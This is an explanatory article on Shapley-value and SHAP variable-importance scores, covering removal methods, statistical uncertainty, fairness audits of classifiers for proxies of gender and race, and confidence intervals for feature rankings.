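# Shapley-based variable importance for machine-learning models: rankings, their uncertainty, and audits for sensitive attributes

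## The Shapley value as a score for a model's variables

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among the players who produced it together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by working together. In machine learning, the players are a model's input variables, such as a person's age or number of prior convictions, and the payoff is the model's prediction or its accuracy. Analysts use each variable's share of the payoff as a score to rank variables by importance, and auditors use these scores to check whether a model relies on race, gender or age.

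A predictive model is a function that takes the values of some variables (also called features) and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A learning algorithm fits the model to a training sample, a set of past cases with known outcomes, by looking for a function with a low loss. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted and actual values. In a small linear model, anyone can read off the weight of each variable. This is not possible with a neural network or a collection of several hundred decision trees. Such a model is called a black box because people can feed it inputs and observe its outputs but cannot follow how it computes them. Most Shapley-based scores need only those inputs and outputs.

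### Dividing a payoff

A cooperative game has d players and a value function v, which assigns to every set S of players the payoff v(S) that they would earn on their own. Owen (2022), in *Variable importance and explainable AI*, borrows an example from the Bank for International Settlements. Each of three players would earn $4 million alone. Players 1 and 2 would earn $9 million together, players 1 and 3 $10 million, and players 2 and 3 $11 million. All three together earn $15 million, and the problem is how to split it among them.

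Suppose the players arrive one at a time, in random order, and each takes the amount by which their arrival raises the payoff. Player 1 arrives first in two of the six possible orders and takes $4 million each time. In two others, player 1 arrives second and takes $5 million if player 2 is already there or $6 million if player 3 is. In the remaining two, player 1 arrives last and takes $15 million − $11 million = $4 million. Player 1's Shapley value is the average of these six amounts, $4.5 million. The same calculation gives player 2 $5 million and player 3 $5.5 million. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the quantity as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

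Many orders lead to the same calculation, since all that matters to a player is who has already arrived. Grouping those orders gives the usual formula for the Shapley value of player a:

φ(a) = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain a, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of players in S. The weight w(S) is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before a. There are |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! such orders, because the members of S can be ordered in |S|! ways and the players after a in (d − |S| − 1)! ways. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single other player, and 1/3 for the pair of others. The weights sum to one, so the Shapley value is a weighted average of marginal contributions.

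Shapley proved that only one rule has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the payoff of the full group minus the payoff of the empty set. In the example, 4.5 + 5 + 5.5 = 15.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every set of the others receive the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any set receives nothing.
- Linearity: if the payoffs of two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of the two separate shares, and multiplying all payoffs by a constant multiplies the shares by the same constant.

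The theorem takes v, the function that assigns a worth to each set of players, as given and singles out one way to divide the payoff. The payoffs for a team of workers may be on record, but somebody has to choose them for the variables of a model, because a model fitted on ten variables normally cannot make a prediction from three.

### From game theory to SHAP

Statisticians faced the problem of dividing credit among predictors in linear regression well before machine learning did. When two predictors are correlated, they share part of the variation they explain, and whichever enters the regression first gets credit for the shared part. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, traces one solution to a 1980 proposal by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who averaged each predictor's contribution over all orders of entry. This average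 is the Shapley value when v(S) is the share of the outcome's variance that a regression on the predictors in S explains. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, started from Shapley's rule and applied it to regressions whose correlated predictors made the usual coefficients unreliable. Grömping writes that they "reinvented" the older method.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, shifted the focus to single predictions. They divided a classifier's prediction for one case among the variables to explain why the model, which sorts cases into categories, treated that case as it did. The number of sets of variables doubles with each added variable, so exact calculation is feasible only for models with few variables. They instead approximated the values from random samples.

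The most widely used version is now SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A SHAP value is the Shapley value of one variable for one prediction, in the units of the model's output. By efficiency, a person's SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output for that person and its average output. If a model predicts a default risk of 20% on average and 35% for one applicant, the applicant's SHAP values might be +10 points for income, +8 for past arrears and −3 for length of employment, which add up to the 15-point difference. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods shared this additive form, and that Shapley values are the only scores of this form that satisfy three conditions they considered desirable. One of these, consistency, requires that a variable's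 score not fall when the model changes so that the variable contributes more.

Each SHAP value applies to a single case, but ranking variables requires one number per variable. The usual choice is the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of a variable's SHAP values over many cases, ignoring their signs. These cases form the explanation set, which may be the training data, a held-out test sample or some group of special interest. If the signs were kept, a variable that pushes half the predictions up and the other half down by the same amount would score zero.

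A ranking can also be based on the loss. In that case, v(S) measures how well the variables in S predict the outcome across a whole population, and the Shapley values divide up predictive performance instead of a prediction. SAGE and SPVIM, both discussed later with the intensive-care data, work this way. The two kinds of score can disagree, because a variable can change a model's predictions a great deal without making them more accurate.

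### Three ways to remove a variable

For any payoff, computing v(S) means working out how the model would behave with only the variables in S. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that remove variables and classifies them partly by how they do so. Three ways of removing variables matter most for Shapley scores.

Refitting means training a separate model on each set S of variables and using that model's prediction as the prediction from S. Shapley regression takes this approach, which requires a lot of computation because 20 variables have 1,048,576 subsets. The resulting scores also describe the whole family of models, even though only one is meant to be used.

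Marginal removal keeps the same model and fills in the missing inputs. To find v(S) for one person, it keeps that person's values for the variables in S, copies the values of all the remaining variables from another case picked at random, and runs the model on the hybrid. It repeats this with other random cases and averages the outputs. The copied values are drawn without regard to the values that stay. In symbols, v(S) is the expected value of f(x_S, X_rest), where f is the model, x_S is the person's values for the variables in S, and X_rest is a random draw of the others. For a linear model, a variable's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the person's value minus the variable's average.

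Conditional removal also averages the outputs of a single model, but takes the missing values only from cases that match the person on the variables in S. If S contains age and the person is 70, the missing employment status comes from other 70-year-olds. The value v(S) is the expected model output given x_S.

Marginal removal can combine values that no real person could have. Owen's examples include a graduation date earlier than the date of birth and a home in Los Angeles County, Colorado, and he distrusts any explanation that depends on a model's output for such inputs. Conditional removal avoids these inputs but is harder to estimate, because with more than a few variables, hardly any recorded cases match a given person on all of them. The analyst then has to model how the variables depend on one another or accept approximate matches.

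Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional removal but, to make it computable, assumed that the variables were independent, which turns it into marginal removal. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that the marginal version has since become dominant in both research and the most common software, although *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two "a source of controversy".

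### Group and postcode: a worked example

A model with two inputs shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose A records whether a person belongs to a group and Z records which of two postcodes they live in. Each variable is 0 for half the population and 1 for the other half, and the two agree for 90% of people. The model ignores A and outputs Z, so for a person with A = 1 and Z = 1 it outputs 1.

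If nothing is known about the person, the expected output is the population average, 0.5. If Z is known, the expected output is 1, whether or not A is also known. The removal rules give different values when only A is known. Marginal removal draws a postcode from the whole population, so the expected output stays at 0.5. Conditional removal draws it from people with A = 1, of whom 90% live in postcode 1, so the expected output rises to 0.9.

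| Variables kept | v(S), marginal removal | v(S), conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Z only | 1 | 1 |
| A and Z | 1 | 1 |

Two players can arrive in only two orders, each with weight ½. Under marginal removal:

- A scores ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0
- Z scores ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

Under conditional removal:

- A scores ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.2
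- Z scores ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3

Each pair of scores sums to 0.5, the difference between this person's output and the average, so efficiency holds in both cases. But conditional removal gives two fifths of the credit to a variable the model never uses. The example adapts one from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), in which the two variables always agree and conditional removal gives each a score of 0.25. With an agreement rate of p, A's score under conditional removal is (p − 0.5)/2, which is zero when group and postcode are unrelated and increases linearly as they agree more often.

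Janzing and colleagues explain why this does not violate the null player property, although it appears to. The property applies to players in the game that v defines, and under conditional removal A is not a null player, because learning A raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. A is a null input to the model, meaning that the model's output does not depend on it, but Shapley's theorem does not cover model inputs.

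The averages used to rank variables differ just as much between the two removal methods. Under conditional removal, A has a SHAP value of 0.2 for everyone with A = 1 and −0.2 for everyone with A = 0, so its plain average is zero and its mean absolute SHAP is 0.2. Z has an absolute SHAP value of 0.3 for the 90% whose group and postcode agree and 0.7 for the rest, so its mean absolute SHAP is 0.34. Under marginal removal, the mean absolute SHAP is 0 for A and 0.5 for Z.

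Refitting also requires an outcome to train on. Suppose the outcome always equals Z, and let v(S) be the share of its variance that the best model on S explains. The correlation between A and Z is 0.8, so A alone explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance, while Z explains all of it, with or without A. A then receives 32% of the credit and Z 68%. Grömping shows that, in general, when there are two predictors, one with a coefficient of zero still receives credit whenever it is correlated with the other and the other's coefficient is not zero.

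The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used records of 25,535 people from a US health survey to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model but included it among the variables to score. It scored zero under marginal removal, but under conditional removal it received a clear share and the scores of the other variables shrank to compensate. They point out that conditional removal could therefore help an auditor, because a model may depend implicitly, through correlated inputs, on a sensitive attribute that its developers deliberately excluded. A variable that carries such information is a proxy, as the postcode is for the group in the example above. Chen and colleagues add that an auditor can also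 look for proxies in other ways, such as analysing correlations.

### Use, accuracy and cause

A variable can be "important" in at least three senses, which Owen distinguishes. Changing its value may change the model's prediction, removing it may make predictions less accurate, or it may causally affect the real outcome.

The group and postcode example shows how much these can differ. If the model still outputs Z but the outcome always equals A, the model is right for 90% of people without using A. Yet A is the most useful variable to add, because a new model that used it would be right every time. Group membership might cause the outcome, or a third factor, such as family history, might determine both. The recorded values of A, Z and the outcome would be identical in either case, and so would every Shapley score computed from them.

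Grömping makes the causal point with two diagrams. In one, a variable influences the outcome only through two other variables. Once a regression includes those two, the first has a coefficient of zero and adds nothing to the prediction, even though changing it would change the outcome. In the other diagram, the variable with the zero coefficient is a by-product that has no influence on the outcome. Both diagrams are compatible with the same regression equation. A score of zero is reasonable for the by-product, but for the variable that starts the chain, it would badly mislead someone deciding where to intervene.

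Chen and colleagues tested the removal rules on two tasks with different aims. For the first, they trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and asked which scores would best tell applicants how to lower their predicted risk. They set each applicant's variables to the average one after another, in order of their scores, and the ranking from marginal removal cut the predicted risk much faster. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a variable's marginal score is exactly the change in the prediction from setting that variable to its average. The result also concerns only the model's prediction, and an applicant who changes the inputs to lower the predicted risk may not become more likely to repay.

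The second task was to discover which genes matter, using real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional removal recovered more of the 40 than marginal removal. The model was a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one variable from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional removal gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Marginal removal achieved much of the same benefit with a regression that spreads its weight over correlated genes, so the advantage of conditional removal was partly due to the choice of model. The simulation also guaranteed that the 40 genes were causes, which nobody can be sure of with a real drug response.

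### How certain is a score?

Even after an analyst has settled on a value function, the number that comes out could easily have been a little different. There are four reasons:

- Approximate computation: software usually samples some of the sets or orders instead of working through them all, so two runs on the same model and the same cases can return different scores.
- The explanation set: a mean absolute SHAP over one group of people will differ from the mean over another group, even when both come from the same population.
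- The training sample: a different sample of past cases would have produced a different fitted model, and with it different scores.
- The choice among equally good models: a single training sample often allows many models of almost equal accuracy that rely on different variables.

Statisticians describe the first three with a few standard tools. The standard error of an estimate is how much it would typically vary if someone repeated the whole exercise with fresh data. Formally, it is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples. Suppose a variable's absolute SHAP values average 0.30 across 400 randomly chosen people, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of that average is 0.20 divided by the square root of 400, or 0.01.

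A 95% confidence interval for an average over many cases extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.28 to 0.32. If many analysts each drew their own 400 people and built an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average, but any single interval might not. The interval applies only to the average for this one model over the population that the 400 people came from.

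Many scores have no simple formula for the standard error, so analysts turn to the bootstrap. The computer draws 400 people from the original 400 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the score on this sample, then repeats the procedure perhaps a thousand times. The standard deviation of the thousand scores estimates the standard error, and the range containing the middle 95% of them is a simple confidence interval.

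Such an interval reflects only the variation in what the computer redraws. If it redraws the people in the explanation set but keeps the model fixed, the interval omits uncertainty from the training sample, however many repetitions it uses. To include that uncertainty, the computer must redraw the training cases and refit the model each time. Even a thousand refits with one learning algorithm reflect the kinds of model that algorithm tends to produce, so they may not resemble equally accurate models that another algorithm would have found.

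Some analysts want the scores of one fitted model, which they can query as often as they like, while others want the scores of the true regression function, the actual average outcome among people with given inputs, which nobody can observe. Whitehouse and colleagues show that substituting a fitted model for the true function and averaging as usual leaves a bias in the estimated scores. The bias is negligible only if the fitted model converges to the true function faster than any realistic method can. An interval of 0.28 to 0.32 may therefore be sound for the fitted model and still miss the value for the true function.

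## Quantitative Input Influence: asking whether a classifier uses gender or race

An auditor who asks whether a hiring system relies on gender is asking about the fitted model that makes its decisions. In 2016, a year before SHAP appeared, Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* proposed a method for answering such questions. Quantitative Input Influence (QII) requires a dataset of the people the model classifies and the ability to run the model on any inputs, including altered ones.

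### A moving company's hiring decisions

Suppose a moving company screens job applicants with a classifier that takes their age, gender, marital status, education and ability to lift heavy weights. Men can lift more on average, so gender and lifting ability are correlated. An auditor who only compares decisions with gender will find a correlation whichever of the two the classifier uses. Which one it uses matters in US law, because an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

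The auditor therefore runs an experiment on the classifier, which approves 20% of women. When the auditor replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, the number of women approved stays the same. Doing the same with lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%. The classifier is using lifting ability, not gender.

QII turns this experiment into a formula. The auditor picks a quantity of interest, Q, such as the share of women approved, and computes:

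influence of variable i = Q(actual inputs) − Q(inputs with i redrawn)

The new value of i comes from a random member of the population, so this is marginal removal applied to a single variable. In the example, gender has zero influence, and lifting ability has negative influence because women are approved less often with their actual lifting ability than with one drawn at random from the population.

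For one person, Q is 1 if the classifier approves them and 0 otherwise. After a redraw, Q becomes the share of random replacements that lead to approval. An auditor interested only in whether the decision changes can instead use the probability that a redraw flips it. Averaged over everyone, this probability is the share of decisions for which the variable is pivotal.

### Variables that act together

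Redrawing one variable at a time can miss variables that matter only in combination. Datta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that approves only people who are old and have a high income. For a young person with a low income, changing either variable alone doesn't change the decision, so both have zero influence, although changing both would lead to approval. The problem is common in real data. With a classifier trained on census records, for more than half of the 19,537 people they evaluated, no variable had any influence on its own.

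The auditor can solve this by redrawing sets of variables and using the Shapley value to divide the joint effect among them. Let v(S) be the change in Q when the auditor replaces all the variables in S with values that occur together in the data. Suppose half the population is old, half has a high income, and the two are unrelated. For the young person on a low income, v is 0 for age alone and for income alone. Redrawing both leads to approval a quarter of the time, so v for the pair is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The Shapley value assigns −0.125 to each variable.

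SHAP gives the same scores under marginal removal if the model's output is the decision itself. In QII, S lists the variables the auditor replaces, whereas in SHAP it lists those the auditor keeps. This difference doesn't change the scores, because replacing variables one by one in some order produces the same hybrid cases as restoring them in the reverse order, and the Shapley value averages over all orders.

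Datta and colleagues justify the Shapley value differently from Shapley, because they see little reason for influence scores to satisfy linearity. They rely on a later theorem that replaces linearity with monotonicity, which requires that if a variable's marginal contribution to every set is at least as large in one game as in another, its score is at least as large too. The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry. Datta and colleagues say other ways of averaging could suit other settings. One is the Banzhaf index, which gives every set the same weight but does not guarantee that the scores add up to the total.

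### Influence on the gap between groups

The same formula can explain a difference between groups. Here Q is the size of the gap in approval rates between a protected group and everyone else. A variable's influence is this gap minus the gap after the variable's values are redrawn. A positive influence means that the classifier's use of the variable widens the gap. If that variable isn't the sensitive attribute, it is acting as a proxy for that attribute.

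US employment practice usually compares approval rates as a ratio. Under the 80% rule, a protected group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the rate for others. Datta and colleagues instead use the difference between the rates, because the ratio is unstable when approvals are rare.

### Tests on income and arrest records

They tried QII on two datasets. One was Adult, a common benchmark of US census records, which their models used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other was from a US survey of people born between 1980 and 1984, which the models used to predict whether someone had ever been arrested. Both applications were hypothetical, and no employer or police force used the models.

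The table covers four kinds of classifier for each dataset, each trained once with gender as an input and once without. It shows the correlation between gender and the model's output for both versions. For the version that includes gender, it also shows gender's influence, measured as the share of predictions that change when gender is redrawn.

| Data and model | Correlation, gender included | Correlation, gender left out | Influence of gender, when included |
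|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.036 |
| Income, support vector machine | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.044 |
| Income, decision tree | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.023 |
| Income, forest of trees | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.012 |
| Arrests, logistic regression | 0.265 | 0.253 | 0.135 |
| Arrests, support vector machine | 0.247 | 0.260 | 0.149 |
| Arrests, decision tree | 0.262 | 0.257 | 0.116 |
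| Arrests, forest of trees | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.109 |

Leaving gender out necessarily reduced its influence to zero in every case, because a model cannot respond to an input it does not receive. But the correlations barely changed, and two of them rose. The models reproduced almost all of the association between gender and outcome from the other variables.

In the forest trained on income data, marital status had the most influence on predictions. Sex came ninth of 13 variables and race last. In the arrest model, drug history came first, sex second and race fourth of six.

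The order of the variables changed when the quantity of interest was the gap between groups. Redrawing marital status narrowed the income model's gap between the sexes by 9 percentage points, while redrawing sex narrowed it by 7 points. Redrawing a person's relationship within the household widened it by 9 points. In the arrest model, redrawing race narrowed the racial gap by only 1 point, and redrawing drug history widened it by 8 points. Although drug history was correlated with race, the model's use of it made the predictions for the racial groups more alike.

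Datta and colleagues' experiment scrambles an input to a fixed model, so it does not support their inference that an income classifier would be fairer if it did not use the variables that widen the gap. A model retrained without marital status could recover much of the same information from other variables, as the models trained without gender did. The group results also come from redrawing one variable at a time, so they can miss joint effects.

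In another test, they built discrimination into the system by assigning postcodes to people at random and automatically rejecting every member of the protected group in some of those postcodes. As the share of these postcodes grew, the influence of gender rose almost linearly. The measure therefore responds to direct discrimination of known size, although this test did not include a proxy.

### Three individual reports

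For individuals, the paper uses the full Shapley version. In one example, the model classified "Mr. X", a 23-year-old from Vietnam, as having a low income even though he reported capital gains of $14,344. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes, so he might suspect that his ethnicity or country of origin was the reason. According to his scores, the main influences were instead marital status, relationship and education.

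"Mr. Y", aged 27, had even larger capital gains, $41,310, and only a preschool education. He worked in fishing, and occupation counted most towards his low-income classification. The dataset records education twice, as a category and as a number. Datta and colleagues remark that his education seemed unimportant, but their chart ranks the numerical version second, after occupation, among the reasons for the classification.

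"Mr. Z" in the arrest data was a Black man born in 1984 with no history of drug use or smoking. The model still predicted an arrest, and race, age and gender contributed most to that prediction. Race had little effect on the overall gap in this dataset, so a low score for the population does not rule out a large effect on one person's prediction.

A report of this kind took between 7 and 9 seconds for three of the classifiers and 42 minutes for the support vector machine. The calculations used 37,000 random samples, enough that a QII measure had less than a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.01. This guarantee does not cover differences between training runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when a proxy is strongly correlated with another variable of similar importance, the random seed used in training can determine which of the two ranks higher.

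### Direct use and unequal outcomes

In the earlier example, the model outputs postcode (Z) and does not use group (A), so marginal removal gives group a score of zero for everyone. But if an output of 1 means approval, the model approves 90% of people with A = 1 and 10% of people with A = 0. The ratio of the two rates is 0.11, below the 0.8 that the 80% rule requires.

Influence on the gap shows which input the 80-point difference in approval rates comes from. Redrawing A in the model's input leaves the gap unchanged, since the auditor still sorts people by their actual group. If the auditor redraws Z, both groups have a 50% approval rate and the gap disappears. The influence is therefore 0 for group and 0.8 for postcode, so an auditor who looked only at the score for group would find nothing wrong.

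*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, in the SHAP documentation, describes a similar breakdown that starts from SHAP values. For each variable, the analyst compares the two groups' average SHAP values, and by efficiency the differences add up to the gap in average output. Under marginal removal, postcode averages +0.4 in one group and −0.4 in the other, which accounts for the whole gap of 0.8. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that equal averages for every variable are neither necessary nor sufficient for demographic parity, which requires the model's output to be independent of group. Differences in two variables can cancel out, and the distributions can differ even when the averages are equal.

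Conditional removal does give group a score here. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over whether this is a merit or a paradox. An auditor cannot tell from the score whether the model uses group directly or relies on postcode as a proxy. For a person with A = 1 and Z = 1, conditional removal gives group 0.2 if the model outputs postcode and 0.3 if it outputs group. Both scores are positive, although only the second model uses group directly. Marginal removal gives 0 and 0.5 respectively, but it can represent only direct effects, as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out.

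Lawyers distinguish the two questions. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Anderson and Visweswaran, 2025) defines disparate treatment as explicitly treating people differently because they belong to a protected group, and disparate impact as disproportionate harm to such a group from a seemingly neutral rule. An influence of zero for gender is relevant to disparate treatment. Assessing disparate impact requires comparing outcomes, and even a large gap does not establish whether the rule is justified, as the example of the moving company's lifting requirement shows.

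A model can also use a sensitive attribute without producing a gap. Suppose each person tosses a fair coin marked 0 and 1, and the model approves them if the result matches their group code. It approves half of each group, so the gap is zero. Yet switching a person's group code always reverses the decision.

A sensitive attribute can also have a small score for direct use even when including it substantially changes a model's errors. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained and tested models with and without race on records of 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. Race made a modest contribution as measured by SHAP, far smaller than that of the patient's main complaint. But including race reduced the share of admitted Black patients whom the model correctly identified from 53.5% to 43.2%,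 while overall accuracy stayed at 76.75%.

Removing an attribute can cause problems too. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examined a lender's risk models and found that including race and gender would eliminate pricing differences between groups of similar creditworthiness. US fair lending law forbids using them this way.

Evidence that a proxy exists does not show that a model uses it. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) audited models of credit default in Taiwan whose outcomes were nearly equal for men and women. They found that other variables could predict gender with a score of up to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and concluded that the models contained hidden bias. That score describes the data, whereas proxy discrimination, according to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), also requires that the model use the proxy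 and that the protected group fare worse as a result. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) includes the first requirement in its definition of proxy use, which calls for both an association with the sensitive attribute and a causal influence on the model's output.

### An audit from 2026

*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) puts several of these measures into a code editor extension. A developer selects a dataset, and the tool trains a small neural network on it and audits that network. The results may therefore differ from those for the model the developer deploys.

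On the Adult data, the tool ranked age second by SHAP score (0.690), after education (0.891) and just ahead of marital status (0.688). Race scored only 0.010. These scores are in log-odds, so age typically doubled or halved the odds of a high-income prediction, while race changed them by about 1%. Yet the rate of high-income predictions in one racial grouping was only 56.4% of the rate in the other.

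Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari think this contrast suggests discrimination through proxies. The two numbers fit that explanation, but the audit does not trace the gap to particular variables, as measuring each variable's influence on group disparity would. The tool also splits every attribute into two groups at a fixed cut-off. They acknowledge that this is unsuitable for attributes with more than two categories, and race has five in this dataset.

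They also report that 96% of 500 people showed individual discrimination, but this figure is weak evidence of direct use. For each person, the tool varies age, race, sex and native country, averages the predicted probabilities, and measures how uncertain the average is. Someone with a 30% predicted chance of a high income regardless of those four attributes would therefore count as a victim of discrimination. Another of their measures isolates direct use by holding a person's other variables fixed and comparing the lowest predicted probability across the variations with the highest. On average, the lowest was 58.1% of the highest.

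The ranking comes from a single trained network and has no uncertainty intervals. Age is only 0.002 ahead of marital status, so another training run could easily reverse their order.

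## Bike rentals: confidence intervals for the order of SHAP scores

In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) trained a model to predict bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They kept the model fixed and ranked its seven variables by mean absolute SHAP on 1,000 separate explanation sets of 50 records each. In 69.4% of the sets, the order from the top was hour, year, temperature, working day, month, weather and day. In another 29.1%, month and working day swapped places.

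An analyst normally has one sample, which gives one ranking. Neuhof and Benjamini's method uses that sample to work out which ranks each variable could plausibly hold.

### From SHAP values to a ranking

With 50 records and seven variables, the analyst has a table of 350 SHAP values, with a row for each record and a column for each variable. The average of the absolute values in each column is that variable's score, and sorting the scores gives the ranking. The order can change from sample to sample. Working day ranked above month in one sample, with scores of 23.5 and 21.2 rentals, but below it in another, with scores of 22.9 and 23.7.

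Readers tend to remember the order of the variables but not their scores. In a 2023 version of the paper, Neuhof and Benjamini looked at 2021 articles in Nature-group journals that mentioned feature importance. Every article either named only the top variables or treated the scores as an implicit ranking.

Researchers also use the bottom of the ranking to decide which variables to discard. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) showed in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that discarding a variable can be unsafe even if its score is exactly zero. They constructed a model with two inputs whose data all lie on a ring. The first variable's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring, although the model's output there depends on it. This is possible because marginal removal runs the model on hybrid cases that lie off the ring, and they chose the model's outputs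 for those cases to make the contributions cancel out. They recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, which brings the hybrids into the explanation set. A small score then guarantees that dropping the variable has little effect.

### Exact scores for tree models

The bike model is a collection of decision trees fitted with XGBoost, a widely used program. Each tree sorts a case through a series of yes-or-no questions about the case's variables until the case reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The model's prediction is the sum of these numbers across all the trees.

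*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes SHAP values for such models without randomly sampling sets of variables. When a tree splits on a variable whose value is treated as unknown, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. In one example, a tree outputs a disease risk of 80 for people with both fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else, and a quarter of the training cases fall into each of its four leaves. For someone with both symptoms, the expected output is 20 if neither is known, 40 if only one is known, and 80 if both are. A symptom therefore raises the expected output by 20 if it is revealed first and by 40 if it is revealed second, so each symptom's SHAP value is ½ × 20 + ½ × 40 = 30.

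Doing this separately for every set of variables would take too long. TreeSHAP instead goes through each tree once and records what share of the sets of each size leads to each leaf, because the Shapley weights depend on set size. Shapley values are linear, so the values for the whole model are the sums of the values for its trees. With T trees of at most L leaves and depth D, the running time grows in proportion to TLD² instead of TL2^M, where M is the number of variables. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds.

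The result is exact only for the chosen value function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy, lists two options for TreeSHAP, marginal removal and the branch weighting described above, which is called path-dependent. Path-dependent weighting only approximates conditional removal. In the earlier example of group and postcode, if a tree splits only on postcode, the path-dependent score for group is zero, while the score under full conditional removal is 0.2.

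In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) say the algorithm has "zero estimation variability". Repeated runs return the same scores, so Neuhof and Benjamini can isolate the effect of the explanation set.

### Comparing every pair of variables

For a fixed model, a variable's true score is its mean absolute SHAP value over an unlimited number of cases from the same population. The true ranks order the variables by these scores. Neuhof and Benjamini give rank 1 to the least important variable, so with seven variables the most important has rank 7.

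The analyst starts with the table of absolute SHAP values and takes two columns at a time. Subtracting one from the other gives a difference for each case. A paired t-test then compares the average difference with its standard error:

t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

In one sample of 50 records, working day scored 5.0 higher than month. If the per-record differences had a standard deviation of 30, the standard error would be 30/√50 = 4.2 and t would be about 1.2. If the true scores were equal, chance alone would produce a t at least that large in about one sample in eight, so this sample would not settle which feature ranks higher.

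Pairing helps when two variables tend to have large SHAP values for the same cases. If both columns have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of their differences is 0.45 times that of either column. If the columns were uncorrelated, it would be 1.41 times.

Each pair needs two tests, one for each direction, so seven variables need 42 tests. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the variable were not the lower of the two. With so many tests, some would probably give false results by chance, so the analyst applies Holm's correction. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 42, the next by 41 and so on, without letting any adjusted value fall below the one before it. The analyst accepts a conclusion only if its adjusted p-value is at most 0.10, so the strongest result needs an original p-value of 0.0024 or less. If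 the individual tests are accurate, the probability of accepting any false conclusion is at most 10%, however the tests depend on one another.

### From tests to rank intervals

The last step is to count. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, developed the counting rule to compare institutions such as hospitals. With p variables:

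- lowest possible rank = 1 + the number of variables that the tests place below this one
- highest possible rank = p − the number of variables that the tests place above it

Suppose there are four variables, and rank 4 is the most important. The tests establish that variable 1 ranks below variables 2, 3 and 4, and that variable 2 ranks below variable 4. They don't establish the order of variables 2 and 3, or of variables 3 and 4.

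| Variable | Known to be below it | Known to be above it | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2, 3, 4 | [1, 1] |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | [2, 3] |
| 3 | 1 | none | [2, 4] |
| 4 | 1, 2 | none | [3, 4] |

An interval can miss a true rank only if at least one accepted conclusion is false. For example, variable 4's true rank can be below 3 only if variable 1 or variable 2 does not actually rank below it. The probability of any false conclusion is at most 10%, so the probability that any of the four intervals misses is also at most 10%.

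This property, called simultaneous coverage, means that in at least 90% of repeated samples, all the intervals contain their true ranks. Marginal coverage is weaker and requires only that each interval contain its true rank in 90% of samples. With 20 variables, an average of two intervals per sample could then miss their true ranks.

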